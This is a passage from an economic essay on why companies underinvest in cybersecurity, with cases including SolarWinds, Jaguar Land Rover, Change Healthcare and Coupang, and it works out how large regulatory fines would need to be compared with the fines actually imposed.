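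For 75 of the attacks, all followed by a fall in the share price, Kamiya and colleagues compared the lost market value with the companies' bills for investigations, repairs, lawsuits and penalties. The companies lost $104 billion in value, and the bills came to only about 1% of that. This exaggerates the difference, because the comparison leaves out companies whose shares rose. Most of the 75 attacks also had no recorded bills, which the calculation treats as zero. For the 21 attacks with known costs, the bills were about 6.5% of the lost value. That gap is still large, which suggests that investors expected losses beyond these bills.

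Some evidence suggests they were right. Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had lost financial information in an attack with similar companies that had not been attacked, over the three years before and after. Sales growth at the breached companies fell by about 3 percentage points and their credit ratings by a third of a notch, though the statistical evidence for both is fairly weak. Their boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk across the whole company. Competitors' shares also fell, by 0.37% in three days. Kamiya and colleagues conclude that companies and investors learn from a breach that the risk is worse than they had thought. If so, many boards had underestimated it, as one would expect if they had judged it from years without an attack.

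The chief executives lost little. Their total pay was about 6% lower than at the comparison companies, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but the form of their pay changed. The share from bonuses fell by 5 percentage points and the share from stock options by 6.6, while the share from restricted stock, which the executive can't sell for some time, rose by 10.4.

The switch from options to stock matters because options, like the bonus, have a floor. An option to buy shares at today's price is worthless at expiry whether the price has fallen by 1% or by 41%, the drop that a $410 million loss would cause at the example company. Restricted stock loses value with every dollar of damage. Boards have a reason to grant options, since an executive can't spread a career over many companies as an investor spreads savings, and may therefore be too cautious, like Thaler's magazine heads.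 After a breach, boards apparently worry more that executives will take too much risk.

An earlier version of the study, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (2018), found no significant rise in chief executive departures after an attack. It also mentions that Equifax, the American credit bureau, announced replacements for its chief information officer and chief security officer eight days after disclosing its 2017 breach. People in those jobs usually ask for the security budget, and someone above them decides how much they get.

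Even if the 6% fall in pay is real, it would cost an executive on $2 million a year only $360,000 over three years. The example executive would need to expect a further loss of $624,000 from a large breach. But the study averages over breaches of all sizes, most of them ordinary. If boards dismiss chief executives only after the very worst breaches, the average would barely reflect those dismissals.

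Some boards do cut pay openly. On June 30, 2025, the last day of its financial year, the Australian airline Qantas detected a breach that affected about six million customers. The board cut top executives' short-term bonuses by 15 percentage points, as Information Age's *Qantas trims executive bonuses over data breach* reported, and its chair, John Mullen, said this showed a commitment to "a culture of accountability and ownership". Chief executive Vanessa Hudson lost A$250,000, and five other executives lost A$550,000 between them. Investigations were continuing, but Qantas said it was important to deal with the consequences for pay in the same year, according to RTÉ.

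The cut was small compared with the rest of Hudson's pay. Her bonus was still A$2.04 million, according to Business Recorder's *Qantas tightens purse strings on executive pay after data breach fallout* (2025), in a year when Qantas made its second-highest profit ever. Her total pay rose from A$4.38 million to A$6.31 million, according to Bloomberg's *Qantas CEO, Top Executives Lose $522,000 in Pay for Cyberattack* (2025).

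A cut of that size would change the decision at the example company. Hudson's A$250,000 was worth about US$163,000. If the executive expected to lose that much after every ordinary breach, the basic programme would save them an average of about $14,000 a year, more than twice the $6,100 it costs them. A cut of about $70,000 would be enough if it followed every ordinary breach. If the cut were as large as Hudson's, the board would have to impose it after at least 43% of ordinary breaches. Erev's experiment also suggests that people who learn from experience respond better to small, frequent penalties than to large, rare ones. However, penalising the executive whenever a breach comes to light would also give them a reason to keep breaches quiet.

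### SolarWinds and its owners

SolarWinds sells software that organisations use to manage their networks. In 2020, hackers apparently working for the Russian government tampered with that software and used it to reach the company's customers. Schneier's *Why Was SolarWinds So Vulnerable to a Hack?* puts the number of customers exposed at about 18,000, including several US government agencies.

Schneier blamed the owners' pursuit of short-term profit. The private-equity firms Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo had bought SolarWinds for $4.5 billion in 2016 and listed it on the stock market in 2018, according to Axios' *SolarWinds denies insider trading activity ahead of hack revelation* (2020). Schneier wrote that the company had moved much of its software engineering to cheaper programmers abroad. He also cited a report that its update server's password had for a time been "solarwinds123", and a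 security adviser who said he had quit after the company ignored his recommendations. Customers can't see such things when they buy software, and they have already paid by the time a breach reveals them.

In a second essay, *SolarWinds and Market Incentives*, Schneier wrote that SolarWinds' security was bad because bad security was more profitable, and that the company had secretly shifted risk to its customers. He invited readers to "watch and see" whether SolarWinds would suffer in the long run, or whether Thoma Bravo's bet on an insecure product had been a good one.

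The share price fell by 34% within days, according to a shareholder lawsuit reported by SC Media. Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo had sold some of their shares to a Canadian public pension fund on December 7, 2020, six days before SolarWinds disclosed the attack. CRN's *$286M Of SolarWinds Stock Sold Before CEO, Hack Disclosures* put the sale at $286 million, while Axios put it at about $315 million. A 34% fall on $286 million is about $97 million. The pension fund took that loss, at least on paper, instead of the two firms.

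Both firms said they had not known about the attack when they sold. SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that its executives had not known either when they sold their own shares, according to SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Claims Execs Unaware of Breach When They Sold Stock*. The two firms held 70% of the company and controlled six seats on its board, according to Gizmodo's *Investors Sold an Awful Lot of SolarWinds Stock Before Its Hack*, so they bore most of the loss when the share price fell. If they did bet on weak security, they also carried most of the risk to the company.

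The shareholders who sued blamed the breach on budget decisions, which they tied to the owners' business model. They alleged that the defendants made $730 million from selling shares. The case led to a proposed settlement, which does not establish whether the allegations were true. The notice published by the law firm BLB&G lists Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo among the defendants, along with SolarWinds, its former chief executive Kevin Thompson and its head of security, Timothy Brown.

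In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown over what the company had told investors about its security. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), it was the agency's first formal action against a head of security. A judge threw out part of the case, the two sides announced a pending settlement, and on November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the rest and gave up the right to refile it. SecureWorld's *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC* reported that SolarWinds called the dismissal a "vindication".

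The dismissal supports the company less than that suggests. In SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency said only that it was exercising its discretion. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) connects the decision to a wider change in enforcement priorities under the new administration. Personal liability could give the person who sets the budget a reason to care about rare losses, but the only individual the SEC sued in this case was the head of security.

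SolarWinds survived, and in April 2025 the investment firm Turn/River Capital bought it for $18.50 a share. SolarWinds (2025) valued the deal at about $4.4 billion, close to the $4.5 billion that Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo had paid nine years earlier. The share price can't be compared directly with the $21.97 that the pension fund paid in 2020, because in 2021 SolarWinds spun off part of its business and combined every two shares into one.

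The breach did not ruin the company, but it is hard to say whether the bet paid off without knowing how much SolarWinds saved on security and whether spending that money would have kept out a patient, state-backed intruder. Even then, one outcome can't show whether the bet was a good one. Most owners who skip the basic programme at the example company and sell after five years will make money, but one in ten owners making the same bet will see a $410 million breach first.

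## Working out how large a fine would have to be

The example company turns down the strong programme because it costs $0.25 million more per project than the basic one and saves the company only $0.125 million. But it also saves customers, suppliers and the public $0.25 million, because it cuts the risk of a breach by a quarter of a percentage point and each breach does them $100 million of harm. The total saving of $0.375 million exceeds the extra cost, so society should want the company to buy the programme. A fine can make the programme worthwhile for the company if it is large enough and likely enough.

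### Why the company leaves the harm out

Most of the people a breach hurts have no practical way to recover their losses from the company. A victim of identity theft may have had the same details stolen in several breaches, and can't show which one led to the theft. A parts maker that loses a month of orders because a breach has stopped its customer's factory will often have no legal claim. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a White House report, warned that costs like these may lead to "rational underinvestment" by companies.

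Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added this harm to the Gordon-Loeb model in 2015. If *E* is the external harm from a breach, society's net benefit from spending *z* is

$$\left(v - S(z,v)\right)(L + E) - z$$

The only change is that *L* + *E* replaces *L*. At the example company, a breach now costs $150 million instead of $50 million, and the best amount to spend per project rises from $0.125 million to about $0.308 million.

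| Per project, $ million a year | Spending | Company's expected loss | Others' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| Basic programme | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| Best for society | 0.308 | 0.144 | 0.289 | 0.741 |
| Strong programme | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.750 |

The strong programme provides slightly more security than society needs, but its total is within $9,000 of the best possible. Tripling the cost of a breach multiplies the best budget by only about two and a half.

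*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2015 paper found that external harm raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss. For the example company, that limit is $0.37 million and the actual rise is $0.18 million. The 37% figure more safely describes the ceiling on spending, which rises by 37 cents for each dollar of expected external loss, because spending itself can rise faster. Under the example company's formula, a company with an expected loss of $0.125 million should spend nothing. If others also stand to lose $0.125 million, the best budget is about $0.052 million, or 41% of their loss.

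### When a partner's security is weak

Poor security at one company can also change what security is worth to its partners. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) models a large network in which an attacker can reach a company directly or through an infected partner. Each company decides whether to buy protection at a fixed price.

The answer depends on what the protection can stop. Suppose first that it stops only direct attacks. It then helps only if the company would not have caught the infection from a partner anyway, so its value is

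$$(p^{+} - p^{-}) \times (1 - c) \times \ell$$

Here *p*⁺ is the chance of a successful direct attack without protection, *p*⁻ is the chance with protection, *c* is the chance of infection through a partner, and *ℓ* is the loss. When partners neglect their security, *c* goes up and protection is worth less, so each company's neglect gives the others a reason to neglect theirs.

If the protection also stops infections from partners, insecure partners make it more valuable rather than less, and a company whose partners are all careful can save its money and rely on them. Companies spend too little in both cases, though for different reasons.

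The first effect is small unless partners are very insecure. Suppose the basic programme can't stop intruders who arrive through a supplier, and there is a 10% yearly chance that one does. The programme's value to a project falls from $0.25 million to $0.225 million, still well above its price of $0.125 million. The chance would have to exceed 50% before the company should drop the programme. Weak partners are more likely to change the decision when the programme's value was already close to its price.

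A charge for the harm can in principle correct this. La (2017), in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*, studied a network with so many companies that no single one has much effect on the rest. If each company's costs include the harm its choices do to others, then under a mild technical condition the only stable outcome is the one with the lowest total cost. La doesn't expect the model's numbers to hold in practice, and says that measuring the harm correctly is a key difficulty. Two recent attacks illustrate this difficulty.

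### Jaguar Land Rover

In late August 2025, a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) led to a shutdown of its computer systems and stopped its British factories for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit body funded by the insurance industry (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*), estimated that the attack lost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) across more than 5,000 organisations.

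The centre attributed more than half of the £1.9 billion total to JLR itself, according to *JLR hack cost UK £1.9bn in ‘most economically-damaging’ cyber attack* (Williams, 2025). JLR therefore lost at least £950 million, and the other organisations lost at most £950 million between them. That averages no more than £190,000 for each of the 5,000 organisations, but the harm was very uneven. One supplier reportedly dismissed 40 people, almost half its staff, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR & Production Resilience*.

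These estimates come from a model whose recovery timetable was probably too slow. It put JLR's loss at £108 million per week without production and assumed that output would rise in a straight line from October 8 to full production in early January. JLR (2026) reported that production was back to normal by mid-November. If output started from zero, the faster recovery saved JLR about three and a half weeks of production, worth nearly £400 million. The centre used the same timetable for suppliers, so its figure for them is probably too high as well. But it left out JLR's overseas operations and all foreign suppliers and dealers.

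JLR's accounts don't show how much the attack cost in total. JLR (2025) recorded £196 million of costs related to the attack for July to September, and the next quarter added £64 million, but this £260 million doesn't include lost profit on cars that JLR never built. Yearly profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, but JLR (2026) blamed its bad year on American tariffs, weak sales in China and the planned end of older Jaguar models as well as the attack.

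A regulator has to be careful about what else to add to the harm. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, mostly to help its suppliers. JLR had not drawn the loan by the end of March 2026, so the guarantee had put taxpayers at risk but had not cost them £1.5 billion. When a customer gives up waiting for a Range Rover and buys another make, the rival's extra profit offsets part of the harm.

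JLR already had a strong reason to protect itself because it bore at least half of the estimated loss, whereas the example company bears only a third.

### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, processes one in three healthcare claims in the United States, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare attack costing hospitals $2B a week*. A ransomware attack in February 2024 left hospitals and clinics unable to submit claims or receive payment. McDill (2025) wrote in *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* that the attack also exposed the health information of more than 190 million people.

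The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.1 billion in 2024, almost twice the $1.6 billion it first expected, according to Healthcare Dive (2025). CBS News (2025) put the direct cost of the response alone at more than $2 billion. UnitedHealth still made a profit of $14.4 billion that year, and the attack cost it about 0.8% of its revenue, which UnitedHealth Group (2025) reported as $400.3 billion.

The cost to everyone else is much harder to state. In an American Hospital Association survey of about 1,000 hospitals (AHA, 2024), 94% reported a financial impact and 74% an impact on direct patient care. Kodiak Solutions' *Cyberattack on healthcare claims processor costing hospitals $2 billion a week* (2024) estimated the effect on cash flow at $6.3 billion by March 9 for the hospitals in its data.

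The $6.3 billion appears to have been delayed rather than lost, so comparing it with UnitedHealth's $3.1 billion doesn't show that others lost twice as much. An adviser quoted in The Record's *$100 million a day?* called this money "deferred revenue", and later data support that description. Among 476 hospitals that received emergency advances from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, Medicare revenue fell sharply until the end of March, then rose above the previous year's level in April and May, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*. If hospitals received all $6.3 billion three months late and borrowed at 10% in the meantime, the delay cost them about $160 million.

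Some of the money may never have been paid. *Physicians are losing money from Change Healthcare attack*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that 80% of the 1,400 respondents to an American Medical Association survey said they had lost revenue from unpaid claims. If a tenth of the $6.3 billion was never paid, that would add $630 million.

| Breach | Company's own loss | Loss to others |
|---|---|---|
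| JLR, 2025 (UK only) | At least £950 million | At most £950 million |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion | No reliable total; $6.3 billion of hospital cash flow affected by March 9, much of it by delay |
| Example company | $50 million | $100 million |

The total for Change Healthcare depends mainly on the value placed on patients' privacy and on the care they missed. Valued at about $16 per person, the exposure of 190 million people's records would equal UnitedHealth's whole cost, but at $1 per person it would add little to the total. A regulator who sets a fine to match the external harm has to choose a figure like this and can't get it from invoices or accounts.

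### Turning the harm into a fine

We can calculate the fine for the example company because its external harm is known exactly. The strong programme is worth its extra cost to the company only if a breach costs the company at least $100 million on average (the extra $0.25 million divided by 0.0025, the cut in the yearly chance of a breach). The company already loses $50 million per breach, so the expected fine has to add another $50 million. If the regulator fines only one breach in ten, each fine has to be $500 million, or five years of the company's profit.

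An expected fine of $50 million is the smallest that would change which of these two programmes the company chooses. To set it, the regulator must know what both programmes cost and how well they work, which even the company may not know. An expected fine of $100 million, equal to the external harm, requires only an estimate of that harm. The company would then face the full $150 million cost of a breach, so it would have the same reason as society to look for the best protection, including measures unknown to the regulator. If it could buy any amount of security, it would spend $0.229 million per project under the smaller fine and $0.308 million, the best amount for society, under the larger one. If only one breach in ten leads to a fine, each fine must be $1 billion to cover all the harm.

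The economist Gary Becker gave the reasoning behind this division in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people considering breaking a rule compare the gain with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Halving that chance has no effect on them if the punishment doubles. Investigators are expensive, while demanding a larger fine costs the state almost nothing, so in theory the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously.

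A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's rule for a party that sometimes escapes liability is to divide the harm by the chance of being held liable, as in the $1 billion above. But they also showed in 1979 that rare, enormous fines can be a poor policy when the people who face them dislike risk, because the uncertainty itself makes those people worse off. The example company's owners might dislike risk in this way. If they have all their money in the company, and value it by the logarithmic rule described earlier, a fine of about $290 million for one breach in ten would persuade them to buy the strong programme. Persuading shareholders with many other investments would take a fine close to the full $500 million.

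The other limit is what the company can pay. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, meaning that someone who can't pay for all the harm they might do has too little reason to prevent it. The example company is worth $1 billion and has $950 million left after an average breach. If it were fined $1 billion, the regulator would collect $950 million on average, so the expected fine would be $95 million, slightly less than the intended $100 million. But no fine could make the strong programme worth buying unless the chance of a fine after a breach were at least 5.3%. If the regulator fined only one breach in twenty, for example, the expected fine could never exceed $47.5 million.

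Fines are least effective against the largest disasters. If one system exposes all 20 projects and a breach costs the company $8.2 billion, the company is bankrupt before the regulator starts investigating, so a fine takes nothing more from the owners.

### A limit of 4% of turnover

Laws often cap fines, and some set the cap as a share of turnover. At 4%, the most the example company could pay is $80 million. The expected fine reaches $50 million only if

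$$\frac{50}{80} = 62.5\%$$

of breaches draw the maximum. If one in ten does, the expected fine is $8 million, which makes the strong programme worth an extra $20,000 per project to a company that needs an extra $125,000. And even if every breach drew the maximum, the company would still pay less than the $100 million of harm it had done to others.

Delay weakens the fine further. Regulators take time to investigate and companies appeal, and money that a company pays later costs it less today. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, a fine of $80 million that it pays five years after the breach is worth

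$$\frac{\$80 \text{ million}}{1.1^5} \approx \$49.7 \text{ million}$$

If the maximum fine arrived after five years, the company would still be $800 a year per project better off with the basic programme, even if the regulator imposed the fine after every breach. If it arrived after four years, the fine would be worth $54.6 million, which would change the company's choice only if at least 92% of breaches drew it. Without a cap, the $500 million fine for one breach in ten would have to rise to about $805 million to make up for a five-year delay.

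A cap based on turnover also bears little relation to the harm an attack does. For JLR, 4% of the year's £22.9 billion turnover is about £0.9 billion, close to the upper end of what the attack cost others. For UnitedHealth, 4% is $16 billion, which would cover the harm from Change Healthcare even if exposing each person's records did $80 of damage. A small company that holds millions of people's records could do far more harm than 4% of its turnover would cover.

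This assumes that management responds to the company's losses. The executive whose bonus is 1% of profit, and never below zero, responds much less. The strong programme would reduce that bonus by about $50,000 a year. With a $500 million fine for one breach in ten, the programme's protection would restore only about $14,000 of that, because a fine of that size can't cost the executive more than one year's bonus. The fine is large enough to change the owners' decision, but the executive, who signs the budget, is still $36,000 a year better off with the basic programme. An executive who expects to leave within five years may ignore a slow fine.

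### Companies that hide breaches

A company can also lower its expected fine by not reporting a breach. Suppose the example company discovers a breach that nobody else has noticed. If it reports the breach, it faces a 10% chance of a $500 million fine, so its expected fine is $50 million. If it says nothing, there is a 5% chance that the breach comes to light anyway and the regulator imposes the same fine, so its expected fine is $25 million.

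Hiding a breach does more damage than the lost fine. Customers who don't know about a breach can't change their passwords or watch their bank accounts, so the external harm grows. The incentive to prevent breaches also shrinks. An executive who plans to hide them expects a fine of only $25 million per breach. At that level the strong programme is worth $0.1875 million and is again too expensive. The executive may even cut spending on monitoring, since a company has nothing to report if it never finds the intruder.

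Some evidence suggests that managers withhold information about attacks. A 2018 study by Eli Amir and colleagues, summarised by Maréchal and colleagues, compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with those they withheld but that later became known. It found that managers have incentives to withhold information and under-report attacks. In a 2016 model by Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme, companies also have few reasons to disclose. By contrast, Gordon and colleagues found in 2010 that companies that voluntarily discussed information security in their filings had higher market values. But discussing security in an annual report is much easier than admitting to a breach, and successful companies may have more to say.

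A heavier fine for hiding a breach than for having one could encourage disclosure. At a 5% chance of discovery, however, the fine would have to be $1 billion to make silence as expensive as disclosure, and the company would not have that much left to pay it. Raising the chance of discovery works better, because at 20% a fine of $250 million would be enough. Becker's cheap policy of few investigations and huge fines is badly suited to breaches because the company often knows about the offence before anyone else does and can decide whether to disclose it.

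### Fining the victim of a crime

Many people find it unfair to fine a company that criminals have attacked. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that a loose group of cybercriminals first claimed responsibility for the attack on JLR, but investigators now see Russian involvement. If a capable foreign group was determined to get in, perhaps no affordable security programme could have stopped it. In that case, a fine would have moved money from JLR to the state without preventing anything.

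The economic case for fines doesn't depend on blame, because fines are meant to change what companies buy before an attack. A bank that leaves its vault open is a victim of the thieves and also a cause of its customers' losses. But the objection has force even when the fine works perfectly. With the strong programme in all 20 projects, the example company does what society wants, yet it still has a breach every 20 years on average and would go on paying fines for those breaches.

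| Change from the basic to the strong programme, whole company | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Extra security spending | −5.0 |
| Company's own breach losses avoided | +2.5 |
| Expected fines that the company pays | −2.5 |
| Effect on the company | −5.0 |
| Losses to others avoided | +5.0 |
| Fines that the state receives | +2.5 |
| Effect on everyone together | +2.5 |

Society gains $2.5 million a year, but the shareholders are $5 million a year worse off than with the basic programme and no fine. Half of that loss is the cost of better security minus the savings from preventing breaches, and the other half is fines for breaches that happen anyway. A rule that penalised only careless companies would avoid these fines, if courts could tell which companies had been careless.

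The money might also do more good elsewhere. Maréchal and colleagues report that Anderson and colleagues, in two large studies of the cost of cybercrime in 2013 and 2019, favoured spending less on prevention and more on response and law enforcement. Arresting a gang protects all of its future targets, whereas a company's security programme mostly protects that company and the people who depend on it. Fining victims does nothing to encourage arrests, and a company that expects a fine will be slower to call the police.

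### Spending too much

A fine that is too large makes a company buy security that costs more than the harm it prevents. In the example, though, the fine can be well above the external harm and still leave society better off than no fine would. If the company's expected fine were $300 million per breach, three times the external harm, and it could buy security in any amount, it would spend about $0.54 million per project. Spending and losses to everyone would then total $0.82 million, compared with $0.741 million at best and $0.875 million without a fine. The expected fine would have to reach $400 million, four times the harm, for the total to be as high as it is without a fine.

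If hospitals eventually received nearly all of the payments delayed by the Change Healthcare attack, a regulator who counted those payments as permanent losses would have overstated that part of the harm by far more than four times. Overlooking compensation from lawsuits would cause a smaller error. If customers have already won $40 million from the example company, that money is now part of its private loss, and the fine needs to cover only the other $60 million.

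A harder problem is that some security sends attackers to someone else. A burglar who finds one house locked may try the next, and a criminal gang that fails to get into one company can do the same. La notes, in a survey of earlier work, that companies tend to overinvest when their security harms others in this way. Suppose each breach that moves to another company does the same $150 million of total damage. If half of the breaches that the strong programme prevents happen at other companies instead, its value to society falls from $0.375 million to about $0.19 million, which is less than its extra cost. The programme is worth requiring only if fewer than a third of those breaches move.

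## Comparing the fines actually imposed with the fines needed

The example company will buy the strong programme if it expects fines to average $50 million per breach. It has to expect an average of $100 million to bear all the harm it does to others. The laws of several countries allow fines of roughly this size for a company with $2 billion in turnover, but companies that have had breaches usually pay much less.

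### What the law allows in late 2026

Article 83 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets two maximum fines. For breaking the specific rules on security, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For breaking the basic principles of data protection, it is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. Data security is both a specific rule (Article 32) and a basic principle (Article 5), so regulators can often use the higher maximum for a security failure, but they can't add the two together.

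The maximum fines for the example company are $40 million and $80 million. If only the lower maximum applied, the company would be right to refuse the strong programme even if every breach led to a $40 million fine.

The UK version of the GDPR keeps the same percentages, with fixed amounts of £8.7 million and £17.5 million. Separate rules for essential services such as energy and transport set a maximum of £17 million, whatever the company's size. The British government conceded in its policy paper *Enforcement* (2025) that for many larger companies "the maximum fine can be less than the cost of being compliant". Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would raise the maximum to £17 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. The bill was still before Parliament in late November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The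 government also plans to define turnover narrowly, so the 4% may apply to only part of a company's sales.

The EU's equivalent for essential services, the NIS2 directive (text on EUR-Lex), requires member states to set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for "essential" organisations, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones. If a data protection regulator has already fined a company, NIS2 regulators can't fine it again for the same conduct.

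South Korea recently went much further. Its ordinary maximum fine is 3% of turnover, and a company can avoid the fine by proving that it took every security measure the law requires, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026) lists three situations in which the maximum has been 10% since September 11, 2026: a repeated violation within three years, a leak affecting more than 10 million people, and a leak that results from ignoring a regulator's order to fix a problem. The first two require intent or gross negligence. Companies can exclude sales unrelated to the violation. *South Korea overhauls PIPA and ties fines to CEO accountability* (Min, 2026) reports that the new law also makes chief executives personally responsible for supervision.

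The same law reduces the base amount of a fine by up to 40% for companies that had invested in data protection before the breach. This makes a fine of a given size more effective. Suppose the example company would get the full reduction with the strong programme and none with the basic one. If *F* is the average fine per breach before any reduction, the strong programme lowers the yearly cost of fines per project by

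$$0.005F - 0.0025 \times 0.6F = 0.0035F$$

The programme needs another $0.125 million of benefit to be worth its price, so *F* needs to be only about $36 million instead of $50 million. The reduction also partly answers the complaint that fines punish careful companies for bad luck.

Australia's Privacy Act allows the highest maximum penalty. For a serious or repeated privacy violation, the maximum is A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is higher. If a court can't determine the benefit, it uses 30% of the company's turnover during the violation in place of three times the benefit. For the example company, 30% of one year's turnover is $600 million.

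The United States has no general federal maximum fine for security failures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, usually can't fine a company for a first security failure. It negotiates an order instead, and can seek penalties if the company later breaks it. Most of the money companies pay is in settlements with state governments and with customers who sue.

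### What companies have paid

The amounts below come from the regulators' announcements, except for T-Mobile's $350 million, which settled a lawsuit by customers. The percentages are shares of each company's worldwide revenue in a year close to the decision or the breach. The times run from the attack or its discovery to the decision or settlement, and payment can come later.

| Company and year of breach | People affected | Fine or settlement | Share of yearly revenue | Years to decision |
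|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 | 147 million | $575 million settlement | 17% | 1.9 |
| British Airways, 2018 | About 430,000 | £20 million (£183 million proposed) | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Marriott, discovered 2018 | 339 million guest records | £18.4 million (£99 million proposed) | 0.1% | 2.1 |
| Meta (Facebook), 2018 | 29 million | €251 million | 0.2% | 6.2 |
| T-Mobile US, 2021 | 76.6 million | $350 million settlement with customers | 0.4% | 0.9 |
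| Australian Clinical Labs, 2022 | 223,000 | A$5.8 million | 0.8% | 3.6 |
| Capita, 2023 | 6.6 million | £14 million (£45 million proposed) | 0.6% | 2.6 |
| SK Telecom, 2025 | 23.2 million | 134.8 billion won | 0.8% | 0.3 |
| Coupang, 2025 | 37.6 million | 423.6 billion won | 0.9% | 0.6 |

Of these companies, only Equifax paid at least 1% of a year's revenue. For the example company, 1% of revenue is $20 million, and it would still refuse the strong programme even if every breach led to a fine of that size.

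Some of the companies paid more than once. In 2024, T-Mobile agreed to pay the US communications regulator a $15.75 million penalty covering this breach and several later ones, and to spend the same amount on security. Marriott paid US states $52 million the same year. Including these payments would not change either company's percentage much.

In Australia's first case, the court applied the older law, with its lower maximum fine, because the breach at Australian Clinical Labs, a chain of medical laboratories, happened before the maximum rose in December 2022. After a country raises its maximum, it can take years before a company pays a fine under the new rules.

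At the 10% return used earlier, a two-year delay reduces the value of a fine by about 17%, and the 6.2 years in Meta's case reduced it by about 45%. The Korean regulator took less than a year. Shortening the investigations would therefore raise the present value of most of these fines by a fifth or a third, but they would have to be several times larger to change the example company's decision.

### Proposed fines and final fines

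Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells a company the fine it intends to impose before making a final decision. The final fines were lower than the intended ones by 89% for British Airways, 81% for Marriott and 69% for Capita, an outsourcing company that runs pension schemes and other services. The first two decisions came during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had badly hurt airlines and hotels, but the ICO deducted only £4 million from each fine because of it.

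According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), the regulator considered the help Capita had given to the people affected, its work with other regulators, and its security improvements after the attack. Capita then admitted liability and agreed not to appeal. Settling saved both sides years of litigation, but reducing a fine for improvements made after a breach doesn't encourage companies to make them earlier. An executive who knows this may prefer to wait, since most projects never have a breach and the improvements will still reduce the fine if one does. South Korea's reduction for earlier investment encourages companies to improve security before a breach.

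Capita's breach also shows how a company's security budget can figure in a regulator's decision. The company's systems raised an alert within ten minutes of the intrusion, but staff took 58 hours to isolate the infected computer. One lesson in Inside Privacy's *ICO fines Capita £14 million over 2023 data breach* is that companies should give enough resources to their security operations centre, the team that handles such alerts.

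### Coupang

In June 2026, newspapers reported a fine of about 625 billion won for the online retailer Coupang. Of this, 423.6 billion won was for the breach and 201.1 billion was for collecting records of users' activity on other websites without permission, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Fined Record 624.9 Billion Won*. The breach fine alone, worth $315 million, is the largest that South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) has imposed on a single company, according to The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026). On November 5, a Seoul court rejected Coupang's attempt to block the breach fine.

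The PIPC found that a former employee had been able to forge login tokens because Coupang managed a signing key carelessly. *Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns* (Lee, 2026) quotes a business professor, Jung Yeon-sung, who thought the penalty might be "somewhat excessive" and expected Coupang to invest less as a result. The total penalty was close to the $473 million operating income of Coupang's parent company the year before. The breach fine was about two-thirds of the total, or around 60% of that income. Coupang's revenue was 45 trillion won in 2025 (*South Korea fines Coupang $409m in country's largest data breach penalty*, China Daily, 2026), so its profit margin is thin and a fine of under 1% of revenue takes much of a year's profit. A fine of the same share of revenue would take about 19% of the example company's profit.

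Jung's worry about investment is only partly convincing. A new warehouse that was worth building before the fine is still worth building after it, because the company owes the fine either way. Investment should fall only if Coupang now has trouble raising the money, or if it decides that growing in South Korea exposes it to more fines.

A better criticism is that the fines are inconsistent between cases. Duo, a matchmaking company, paid 1.2 billion won, or about 2,800 won per person, after hackers took details of more than 427,000 members, including their religion and marital history. Coupang's fine was about 11,300 won (roughly $8) per person, mostly for names, phone numbers and delivery details. SK Telecom, a mobile operator, paid about 5,800 won per person, based on the figure of 23.24 million people that Park (2026) reports in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. Duo paid so little because South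 Korea caps fines at a share of revenue.

SK Telecom sued in January 2026 to cancel its fine. Lee (2026) reported in the business newspaper ChosunBiz that the head of the PIPC, Song Kyung-hee, rejected the argument that the fine was unfair because the leak had caused no financial damage. People lose time and privacy even when a leak costs them no money, and the economic argument for a fine rests on harm of any kind, including these losses.

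### The chance of a fine

Most breaches that companies report never lead to a fine, and three regulators' figures give a rough idea of the odds.

The ICO receives roughly 10,000 breach reports a year. Most concern mistakes, such as a letter sent to the wrong address, and about a quarter concern cyberattacks. In 2025, it issued five fines after cyberattacks. These included Capita's and the two that Chambers mentions, £3.07 million for a supplier of healthcare software and £2.31 million for a genetic testing company. The five fines amount to one for every 500 reported attacks, or 0.2%.

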